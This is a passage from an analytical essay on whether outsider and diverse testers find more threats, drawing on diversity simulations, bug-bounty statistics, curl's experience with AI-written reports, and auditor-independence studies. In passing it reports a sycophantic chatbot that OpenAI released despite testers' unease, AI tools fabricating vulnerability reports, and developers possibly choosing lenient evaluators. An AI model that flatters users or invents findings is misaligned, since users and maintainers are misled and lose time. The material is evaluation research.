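Thompson had also attacked the simulation, arguing that the random teams won because they were random, not because they were diverse. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But Hong and Page's diversity score is a poor measure of variety. It counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different rules, although both use the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams without using chance, covering as many step lengths as possible, and these teams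 clearly beat random ones. The philosopher Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, had separately argued that diverse teams are stronger than random ones on some measures of diversity. Thompson's explanation therefore seems wrong, at least for this simulation. A team on the ring does better when its members have more different moves between them.

### When skill carries over to new problems

On a ring of random numbers, the best agents are mostly lucky. Neighboring values are unrelated, so a rule's success on one ring doesn't predict how it will do on the next. But an expert should do well on new problems of the same type, as a good judge of cattle can with a new herd.

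Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother. They gave random values only to some positions and joined these with straight lines, so that nearby solutions had similar values. Once these positions were about four apart on average, skill carried over from one ring to another, and teams of the best agents began to beat random teams. Nearly all the best agents now had a step of 1, for climbing a slope, and a step of 12, for jumping over a valley. The lead of the teams of best agents was small. At an average distance of six, they scored 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.756 for the random teams.

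Other changes put random teams ahead again. With an average distance of eight, the best agents won when the longest possible step was 12, but lost when it was 24 or more. Grim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that random teams win if the longest step is at least three times the average distance. Random teams also did better when all members searched at once and then moved together to the best position anyone had found. They tended to win when teams were large and lose when teams were small. Teams that mixed random agents with the best ones did better in many respects than teams of either kind alone.

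If this applies to red teams at all, it favors experts when the threats are familiar. A tester who knows the usual ways to break into a website can use them on the next one. This is much weaker evidence about threats nobody has listed yet, because past success may not predict who will notice them. Many red teams are also small. The missile-defense program had only about half a dozen people on each mission, and a team that small has little room for members who contribute only variety.

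Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, doubt that these models can settle the question. The theorem shows that suitable teams exist, but not whether a particular organization should trade some ability for diversity. In the original simulation, nearly half the random teams of ten had all twelve step lengths, so they could try every one. The best agents had no comparable advantage, because a random ring contains no pattern for an expert to exploit.

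The researchers added a staircase of rising values that agents could climb only with certain combinations of steps, so that expertise could help. They had done the same in an earlier paper, *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021). Teams of the best agents did better when the teams were small and the staircase needed few different steps. Random teams did slightly better when the teams were larger and the staircases more complicated.

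Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model of Hong and Page's, in which a solution is a series of yes-or-no decisions and each agent can reverse certain combinations of them. Random teams had no consistent advantage in this model. Reversing the same decisions twice restores the original, so an agent with four such moves can reach at most 16 solutions, however long it searches. Adding a member with a different move therefore lets the team reach far fewer new solutions than it would on the ring. Reijula and Kuorikoski think diversity probably helps real groups, but they consider these models poor evidence of when it outweighs ability.

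### From one best answer to a list of threats

A red team's success depends on how many threats it finds, whereas a team on the ring produces one answer. Suppose one tester finds the most serious threat to a chatbot and another finds nine lesser ones. The second tester's marginal coverage is nine threats, though that tester would have added nothing if only the best answer counted, as it does on the ring.

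In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to combinations of tools, not to portfolio effects, which are the gains from having a spread of different things. But pooling separate discoveries is a portfolio effect, and the formulas for the probability that a pooled group misses a threat don't support choosing people at random over choosing the best people.

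Even studies in which people work separately often count only one answer from each group. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared groups whose members worked alone with chains in which each person built on the previous person's solution. The better method depended on how skilled the solvers were and how complex the problem was. However, they scored each independent group only by the best solution any member found, whereas a red team's report includes many findings.

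The theorem also assumes away two of the main difficulties in finding threats. It requires that for every imperfect solution, someone in the pool can find an improvement. Applied to threats, this means that at least one person in the pool could find each threat, so the whole pool cannot share a blind spot. On the ring, where that assumption fails, adding more agents from the same pool never gets a team past a position that no one in the pool can improve on.

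Hong and Page also assume that all agents judge solutions in the same way and accept an improvement as soon as one of them finds it. In an organization, an outsider may report a threat that insiders consider unimportant or out of scope. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the sycophantic model, but the company released it anyway.

The model fits better when several people develop a single attack. For example, one tester might get into a company's network but not be able to reach the customer database, while another knows how to get from one to the other. An outsider with an unfamiliar method might well get a team of experts past a point where they are all stuck. But the result is a more complete attack on a target the company already wanted to protect, which is not necessarily a new kind of threat.

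Recognizing a new kind of threat is closer to choosing a problem than to solving one. NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021) summarizes an argument by Justin Sulik and colleagues that diversity may help most in choosing problems. They observe that researchers have struggled to show that diverse groups reliably find better solutions. If they are right, studies that give every team the same problem miss much of the benefit. The idea is appealing for threat models, but it still needs a test in which teams have to find the problems themselves.

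### Team diversity and performance

Research on working teams has mostly measured how well they do their ordinary jobs. It separates job-related diversity, such as in education, profession or years of experience, from demographic diversity, such as in age, sex or ethnicity. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) combined the results of 35 studies. The quality of a team's work had a correlation of 0.13 with job-related diversity and about zero with demographic diversity. Job-related diversity therefore accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in quality.

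Even that small difference between job-related and demographic diversity may partly reflect who judged the teams. Van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg (2012), in *Defying Conventional Wisdom*, combined 146 studies and found that job-related diversity looked better than demographic diversity when people rated the teams' performance, but not when researchers used more objective measures. The raters may have expected a team of varied specialists to do well.

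*The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich et al., 2024) is a much larger analysis, combining 2,638 results from 615 reports. Wallrich and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives a preferred answer. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all correlated positively but weakly with performance, with average correlations below 0.1. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex tasks and creative ones. Looking for unfamiliar threats is plausibly such a task, but even there an organization shouldn't expect much from diversity alone.

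These averages don't test the miss-probability formulas. Teams that work together have to communicate, agree and divide up tasks, and the effort this takes may cancel out what they gain from different ideas. Two red teamers who search separately and combine their lists avoid most of this effort. The analyses also don't measure which threats or kinds of threat a team finds, so a team could spot an important danger without getting a better performance score.

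Demographic differences are a poor guide to how people think. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* describes surveys and simulations by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett, who found that people of similar backgrounds can still think quite differently. For predictions and estimates, diverse groups usually did little better than groups of similar people. Demographic differences may matter for other reasons when red teamers judge whether an AI model's answer is harmful, but that is a separate question from whether they search differently.

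### Solvers from distant fields

The most encouraging evidence for outsiders comes from open innovation contests, in which companies publish scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) covers 166 such problems, which came from the laboratories of large companies and attracted more than 12,000 scientists. Anyone could enter, and the judges did not know who had submitted each solution. Solvers were more likely to win the further the problem was from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to their being further from the center of the scientific establishment.

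This is a better test of background than most research on teams, because the solvers worked outside the companies and the judging was blind. But the solvers chose which problems to enter. A chemist who enters a biology contest has probably noticed that the problem resembles familiar work, and chemists who see no resemblance stay away. The result therefore doesn't mean that a company should hire a chemist and assign them a biology problem. Companies also tend to publish problems that their own scientists have failed to solve, which favors people who approach them differently. People from outside the field could do worse on problems that specialists solve easily.

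Open contests also attract far more people than a red team can hire. With over 12,000 scientists and 166 problems, each problem drew more than 70 people on average, and the company could ignore everyone whose solution failed. An organization that hires two outsiders has to pay both, whether or not either has the right idea. The contests show that people from distant fields can sometimes solve problems that specialists cannot, but the companies had already identified those problems, so the contests don't show that outsiders would notice a danger the companies had missed.

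### Real and assigned dissent

A red team often has to disagree as part of its job, and people respond differently to someone assigned to argue a position than to someone who believes it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate role had three versions, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more original solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did.

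In a related experiment, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even make people think of more arguments for what they already believed (*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, 2001). Something similar may happen when an organization commissions a challenge to its threat model, answers each objection, and becomes more confident in its original list of threats.

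Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, found a similar difference with 201 employees and managers instead of students. Participants made a decision in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Groups often look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

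None of these experiments counted threats, and their participants could only argue. A red teamer who can show that an attack works doesn't need to be sincere, because the leaked data is just as convincing either way. Sincerity probably matters more when people disagree about what belongs in the threat model, such as whether users will rely on a chatbot's legal advice in court. An outsider who has seen that happen and is worried about it may change more minds than one who has been told to think of objections, provided the brief allows them to raise it.

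## What outside hackers find that in-house testers miss

Software companies have unusually good records of what outsiders find because many of them pay for reports of flaws through bug bounty programs, which usually reward only the first person to report each flaw. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, started one in 1995, and the Pentagon followed in 2016. The records count individual flaws, nearly all of familiar types, so they are good evidence of how many instances of known threats outsiders add but poor evidence of whether outsiders notice new kinds of threat.

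### How testers and hackers search

*Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 25 people who look for software flaws. Some were testers, who check a company's programs before release, and others were hackers, who look for security flaws afterward, often for bounties. Both groups described much the same process of gathering information about a program, working out how it behaves, finding and exploring the places where an outsider could influence it, deciding whether anything odd is a security flaw, and reporting it if so. The groups differed mainly in experience, as hackers had seen a wider variety of flaws, while testers mostly knew one code base.

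Inside access helps testers most in the early steps. They can ask the developers how a feature works, read the design documents and look up old bugs. An outside hacker usually has to work this out from public documents and the program's behavior.

Broad experience matters more when something odd turns up. Suppose a shopping app briefly shows a customer someone else's delivery address. A tester who knows only that app may record a display error, while a hacker who has seen other shops leak private data will suspect another leak. Hackers gain this experience by working on many programs, practicing on deliberately flawed ones, and reading other people's bug reports.

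Access also helps when testers report flaws, because they know the developers and share their vocabulary, whereas a hacker has to convince strangers. But access may hinder the search if a tester who has learned from the developers what a feature should do checks only for that and never asks what else it could do. Testers who spend years on one code base also have less time to see how other programs fail.

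The interviews explain why hackers and testers might find different flaws, but they are people's own accounts, and nobody counted what each group found. The two groups also do different jobs, so differences in what they find may not come only from being inside or outside the organization. A hacker's advantage seems to come largely from having worked on many programs, which an employee can do too. Votipka and colleagues therefore recommend better security training for testers.

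### Inside and outside reports on two browsers

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) counted flaws in Mozilla's Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind most of Google Chrome. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022.

To separate outside reports from internal ones in Chromium, the researchers began with the reporter's email address and generally treated Google and Chromium addresses as internal. But employees and automated tools sometimes posted flaws that outsiders had sent to Google privately, so the researchers also searched the comments for thanks and rewards. They identified the original reporter for 98 percent of the valid outside reports. For Firefox, they started from labels and bounty marks, then found about 650 reports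 that looked internal but had come from outside. They could distinguish internal and outside reports in 97 percent of cases.

A few people fitted neither group well. One had worked on Google's Chrome security team until 2013 and later reported flaws for rewards. Atefi and colleagues classed this person as external, which is right for employment and pay but wrong for familiarity with the system. "Internal" also includes ClusterFuzz, Google's automated tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, so the comparison is between outside hunters and a company's staff and automated tools combined.

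| | Chromium, internal | Chromium, external | Firefox, internal | Firefox, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 13,137 | 12,221 | 4,229 | 1,837 |
| Most common type of flaw | Memory-bounds error | Expired pointer | Memory-bounds error | Memory-bounds error |
| Most affected part | Page display engine | Page display engine | JavaScript compiler | Page structure and HTML |
| Share affecting the stable release | 50.1% | 78.9% | 45.9% | 57.8% |

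In a memory-bounds error, a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task. With an expired pointer, it keeps using memory it has already released. Both mistakes are old and well documented.

The groups differ most clearly in the last row. The public uses stable releases, while development releases are used mainly by testers and bug hunters. Outsiders concentrated on stable releases: 1,297 of them reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases, and only 198 in its development releases. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from when in the release cycle they looked. When Atefi and colleagues compared only reports on stable releases, memory-bounds errors were the most common type for both groups in both browsers.

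Even then, inside and outside reports showed statistically significant differences in type of flaw, part of the browser, programming language and severity. But with thousands of reports, even differences too small to matter much can be statistically significant. For example, outside reports were more common among critical flaws, but the gap was slight in Firefox, where about 26 percent of outside reports were critical, almost the same share as among all Firefox reports with a severity rating.

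Atefi and colleagues plausibly conclude that bounty programs complement the expertise of internal teams. But the fact that the two groups found a different mix of flaws does not prove that insiders would have missed what outsiders found. Credit typically goes to whoever reports a flaw first, so an outsider may be credited with one that an employee would have found the following week. The researchers also sorted flaws by an existing catalog of software weaknesses, so their comparison could not have shown whether either group recognized a kind of threat outside that catalog.

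### How often two people found the same flaw

Duplicate reports give some idea of how much different people's findings overlap. Atefi and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person reported it again. In stable releases, this happened to 8.6 percent of flaws in Chromium and 9.3 percent in Firefox. In development releases, the figures were 4.3 percent for Chromium and 12.4 percent for Firefox.

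These percentages probably understate how often different people could find the same flaws, because nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed. Google fixed flaws in Chromium's development releases after about 12 days on average, compared with 81 days for stable releases, which may be why people rediscovered fewer flaws in the development releases. Programs also rarely reward duplicate reports, so hunters have little reason to write up a flaw they suspect someone else has already reported.

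Rediscovery was most likely in the first few days after a report, then became less likely, with a long tail. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for years. In other words, the miss probability θ varies a good deal from flaw to flaw, as it did in the railway experiment.

For almost every flaw, though, θ must be very high for any single person. If only a hundred people were examining stable Chromium at any one time, and together they had an 8.6 percent chance of finding a reported flaw again before its repair, each had on average less than one chance in a thousand of finding it. When everyone misses nearly every flaw, any two searchers will find few of the same ones, even if both are employees. Low overlap in a program as large as a browser is therefore a reason to search more, but little evidence about whether outsiders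 should do the searching.

A better test would count how many of the flaws reported by outsiders were also found independently by insiders, then compare that overlap with the overlap between two groups of insiders. Atefi and colleagues' rediscovery rates do not allow this comparison because they combine inside and outside reporters. The counts also cannot simply go into the capture-recapture formula, since the two groups often examined different releases.

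### Whether attackers use the same flaws

The value of a bug report depends more on whether attackers would find the same flaw than on whether employees would. A report is worth most if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before anyone who would report it. If no attacker would ever have found it, fixing it achieves little, and publishing the fix may draw attention to the flaw in copies that users have not updated. Atefi and colleagues therefore looked for flaws that attackers were known to have used, and found 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

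All of the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79 percent of those that outsiders reported. The exploited flaws were also more serious. In Firefox, 62.5 percent were critical, compared with 26 percent of those that outsiders reported. The part of Firefox with the most exploited flaws appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports. But outsiders did report many memory-bounds errors, the most common type of exploited flaw in both browsers.

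These comparisons are only suggestive because there are so few cases. They also leave out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that a hunter reported in time to prevent an attack. If hunters are good at finding the flaws attackers would exploit, some of their best results will be missing from the list of exploited flaws.

Atefi and colleagues suggest using rewards to steer hunters toward the flaws attackers are likely to exploit. Firefox's program has moved in that direction. According to *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), it now reserves its highest reward category for attacks that take control of the browser's main process, which runs outside the protective enclosure around other parts. This should draw attention to serious flaws, but a list of rewards also shows hunters which threats the organization already has in mind. Someone who notices a danger that isn't on the list may earn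 nothing for reporting it.

### Why each hunter's finds run out

Bounty hunters also tend to find less the longer they stay with one program. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examines rewards from 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations. The records cover roughly the platform's first two years, up to February 2016.

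Let k be the number of rewarded flaws a hunter has found in one program. Maillart and colleagues estimated how quickly the frequency of a kth find falls and how quickly the hunter's total earnings rise. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff:

k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45

Within a single program, a hunter's tenth find is only about 1.4 percent as frequent as a first. Later finds pay somewhat more, so total earnings by the tenth find are about 25 times as high as after the first, but the expected payoff is still only about 35 percent of what it was at the start. For a hunter who moves among programs, the frequency falls much more slowly, as k^−1.05, where k is the number of finds, and the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19. Hunters therefore have a financial reason to move on to other programs.

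Maillart and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that Brady, Anderson and Ball proposed in 1999. Each person who examines a program has particular skills and habits, so they try things that others would not and find some flaws that others have missed. After that, the remaining flaws are much harder for them to find, because people can't easily change how they think. A new hunter can easily find a different set of flaws.

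The evidence fits this theory but does not quite establish it. A hunter's returns could fall because the hunter has reached a blind spot, or because the hunter has stopped looking, perhaps out of boredom or because another program pays better. Maillart and colleagues had no record of how much time anyone spent searching, and they did not measure differences in skill or thinking.

Programs with more hunters received more valid reports. The number of rewarded flaws was roughly proportional to the number of hunters raised to the power of 1.10, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many. Maillart and colleagues take this to mean that programs gain more than proportionally from recruiting more hunters.

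That is hard to reconcile with the miss-probability formulas, in which each extra searcher of the same kind finds fewer new faults on average than the last. The discrepancy is probably because the 35 programs covered different software. A large company with many websites has more flaws to find and attracts more hunters. The data also cover only rewards, so people who searched and found nothing are probably missing, which makes each additional hunter look more productive. The result supports recruiting many hunters, but it doesn't show that doubling the number of hunters on one product would double the finds.

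### The pull of new programs

Most programs received a burst of reports soon after launch. The rate then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A program would get about 40 percent as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about a fifth as many per week after a year. Among the exceptions, Twitter's program received reports at a nearly constant rate, and reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

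New programs took some attention away from existing ones. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' analysis, each program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program that month. Younger programs lost the most, although the researchers had expected older ones to. Higher rewards at the new programs also seemed to draw hunters away, but this effect was statistically weak.

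A bounty program can stop receiving reports while its software is still unsafe. The remaining flaws may be hard to find, or the hunters may have moved to other programs. Organizations also pay more for later finds. On average, a program that had rewarded twice as many flaws had paid about 2.4 times as much in total.

Maillart and colleagues recommend that programs put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping successful ones, and that they invite people back when a major update adds something new to inspect. They criticize Uber for using its 2016 bounty program to choose which hackers to hire. In their view, hunters complement one another, so no small group of employees can replace a changing crowd. Hiring may also discourage hunters who do not expect a job offer. The falling returns partly support this view, since a hacker who joins the staff will probably find fewer flaws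 in the same product over time. But an employer can tell staff to keep working on the hard flaws that a hunter would abandon for an easier program.

### A few productive hunters and many useless reports

Finds are spread unevenly among outside hunters. Maillart and colleagues found that hunters with more than a given number of finds in one program outnumbered those with more than ten times that number by about 43 to one. If the same pattern held for all hunters, the most productive fifth would make a little over half of the finds and the rest nearly half, so neither group would be dispensable.

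An open program doesn't need to know in advance who the best hunters are, because it pays for results. An organization that hires two or three outsiders by reputation takes more of a risk, and one that picks them at random will probably get people with only a handful of finds.

Both the browser study and the study of bounties leave out a lot of work. Atefi and colleagues kept only valid reports, and Maillart and colleagues counted only rewarded ones, but someone has to read all the others. Curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, shows how much work that can be. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the share of reports that the project confirmed as security flaws at around 15 or 16 percent, about the same as in 2024. That is six or seven reports for each confirmed flaw. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports*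 (2026) puts the time needed to process a single report at anything from hours to days.

Even an unpaid outsider's find takes up employees' time, which they could have spent searching themselves. A fair comparison with hiring one more in-house tester has to include the hours employees spend on outside reports that lead nowhere.

### What AI tools have changed

That burden rose sharply in 2025, when curl received far more reports that AI systems had largely made up. Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. The share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5 percent. At the end of January 2026 the project closed its bounty program, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. But *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk that February in which Stenberg acknowledged that AI tools sometimes find flaws that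 other tools have missed.

The situation changed again within weeks. From March 2026, curl received reports at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with some help from AI, and the confirmed share recovered. By October, Stenberg (2026) reported in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared and that all of the hundreds received in recent months had involved AI. The reports were typically accurate, though far too long, and often included a working demonstration of the problem, which had once been among the harder things for a hunter to produce.

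Companies that still paid bounties described a less encouraging experience, with many invalid reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or low quality. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty program for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid.

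Money may explain part of the difference, since curl no longer pays, so people have less reason to send in guesses. Different definitions of a valid report may also explain some of it. Stenberg considers a report accurate if it identifies a real bug, even one with no effect on security, but a bounty program might well reject such a report as invalid.

In a November test, a free scanning service that curl had joined, run by the AI developer Anthropic, reported 45 security flaws. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's developers confirmed five of them, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found nothing wrong in three cases. In the last case, the AI had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something real, but only 11 percent concerned security. The project had recently raised its standard for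 what counts as a minor security flaw, which lowered that percentage somewhat.

Stenberg also observes that if Anthropic had not reported these flaws, someone else with similar tools would probably have done so. If so, the scan added less coverage than even the five confirmed flaws suggest. Individual hunters also duplicate each other's findings at curl, which Stenberg attributes to several people running the same tools. In April he noted that the duplicate reports had become too detailed for humans to have written them independently. A hundred outsiders using the same AI model may search more like one outsider than a hundred, although different models miss different bugs, as the tests on Windows components showed.

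Insiders have AI tools too. Google's *chrome stronger with every update* reports that the Chrome security team has used language models to search for flaws since 2023, and in early 2026 built a system of AI agents around Google's Gemini model. The curl developers use AI to analyze and review their own code. An outsider whose main contribution is to run a widely available model over public code now offers little that an employee couldn't do at the same cost.

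Bounty programs have begun to change what they pay for. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and, according to SecurityWeek, expects a higher total in 2026 even though some individual rewards may fall. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company as now preferring short reports with concrete proof that a bug exists. AI has made long explanations easy to write, and Google's tools can now explain a bug and suggest a fix.

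Deciding whether an oddity is a security flaw is the step that remains difficult, and the one where hackers' varied experience helped them most. Stenberg finds that AI systems are still poor at it, as are human reporters. The curl project is now short of people to judge reports. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a flood of reports that had brought the main developers close to their limit. Since October 26, the project has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly and keep only the more serious ones private. More than 90 percent of reports in recent years were of low or medium severity. Anyone can now help to assess a minor report, write the advisory or work out when the flaw first appeared, so the project is asking outsiders to judge flaws as well as find them.

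## What familiarity and payment do to auditors

Bounty hunters earn money only by reporting flaws. Auditors receive a fee whether or not they find anything, often from the company they audit, and many return to the same client year after year. Being paid by the client gives an auditor a financial tie to it from the start, and repeated visits add familiarity, so these auditors are not fully outsiders. Researchers have measured how both affect the number of problems that auditors report. They counted known kinds of problem, such as locked fire exits and false accounts, so their results provide little evidence about whether an auditor would notice a danger that nobody had thought to check for.

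### Nearly 17,000 factory audits

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often require them to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labor, wages and fire safety, and hire auditing firms to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing firm conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factory had locked exits, unmarked aisles or too few first-aid supplies. The researchers left out subjects that auditors interpreted differently from country to country, such as the right to organize. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

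Some factories have more violations than others regardless of who inspects them, so Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory. They also adjusted for how many audits the factory had already had. Auditors reported about 0.9 fewer violations in second audits than in first ones, and about 2.8 fewer in fourth audits, presumably because factories had fixed some of the earlier problems. Without this adjustment, returning auditors would have looked lax even if they weren't, because they can appear only in second or later audits.

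The comparison also depends on how the firm chose its auditors. If it had sent familiar auditors to factories it expected to have few violations, those auditors would have reported fewer for that reason alone. Managers told the researchers that they assigned auditors based on language skills, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor on each team. The buyers, not the factories, nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay.

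| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The team was all female, not all male | 0.35 more (6%) |
| The team was mixed, not all male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more (2%) |

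These effects are modest. A team with a returning auditor would report 6.2 violations where the average audit reported 6.5, or about one fewer for every three audits. Two extra training courses for the team's best-trained member would roughly offset that. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a falsified payroll. Having a graduate degree, by contrast, made no detectable difference. Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though each additional year of service added less than the one before.

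Mixed teams did not report significantly more than all-female teams, so the result is better evidence for putting at least one woman on a team than for mixing men and women for its own sake. The effect is also small, like most effects in research on team diversity.

### Noticing less or reporting less

A returning auditor who remembers last year's problems may check those again and overlook new ones. Another may have come to like the factory's managers and let a violation pass. Short and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed, because their data contain only what the auditors wrote down, and nobody independently checked the factories for violations.

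The other results are just as hard to interpret. Auditors told the researchers that female workers speak more openly to women, which would help a team notice more. But earlier research on government workers suggests that women apply rules more strictly, which would lead them to report more of what they notice. A longer list of violations also isn't always better, since it may include more trivial ones. Comparing audits of the same factory removes the effect of lasting differences such as industry, but something else may have changed between audits.

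Missing a violation can be much more serious than the figure of a third of a violation suggests. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. The standard forbade both, so the auditors needed only to notice and record these hazards, which took no unusual imagination.

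In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Short, Toffel and Hugill argue that their findings support rotating auditors and not letting organizations pay for their own audits. But familiarity also saves money, which weakens the case for rotation. Several managers said that auditors who knew a factory could finish sooner. If sending the same auditor again cuts the cost of an audit by more than about 4 percent, the firm could spend the savings on more audits and report at least as many violations overall.

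Familiarity has a larger effect in restaurant inspections, where the inspectors work for the government and so have no client to keep. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections in Florida and accounted for differences in how strict inspectors are. A new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors look harder at a restaurant the first time they see it. If so, familiarity affects what inspectors notice, although they could also report less because they have become friendly with a restaurant's owner.

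Florida got a similar improvement without changing its inspectors. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2013), Jin and Lee found that detected violations rose by 11 percent when the state introduced a handheld device that reminded inspectors of about 1,000 possible violations. The two figures have different baselines, so they do not show which method is better, but they suggest that existing staff could find some of what a newcomer finds. But the device could only remind inspectors of violations that someone had already listed. A similar checklist could make a search for known threats more thorough, but it would not add new ones to the threat model.

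### The Gujarat experiment

The factory study compares different auditors' reports, while an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also measured the pollution that auditors should have reported. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

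The old audit system had obvious problems. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Plants could also shop around for a lenient auditor, as an AI developer might if it could choose and pay its own evaluators.

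The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of almost equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other group, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
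- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen.

The readings for airborne particles show the misreporting most clearly. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor bribed to protect a dirty plant would have no reason to make a clean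 one look worse, so these reports suggest that some auditors wrote down a plausible number without measuring.

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Plants in both groups knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which would make an honest audit look false when the engineers arrived unannounced. But most of the discrepancy disappeared under the new system, even though plants there had the same opportunity. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where auditors put 39 percent of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' checks.

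The new system changed how the same firms reported, so its effect did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The auditors had the same background and training in both cases, but the reward for looking properly and telling the truth was different.

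This is much stronger evidence about conflicts of interest than the 8 percent difference in factory audits, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system and the engineers supplied an independent measurement. But it does not isolate the effect of who pays, because the researchers introduced the first three changes together, and assigning auditors at random probably also gave many plants an auditor they did not know. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the new pay helped too, but every plant under the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the system depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

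On paper, Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the license of a firm that filed false reports. Neither rule prevented the false readings. Rotating auditors does little good if the next client also wants a lenient one, because an auditor can take a reputation for leniency from one plant to another.

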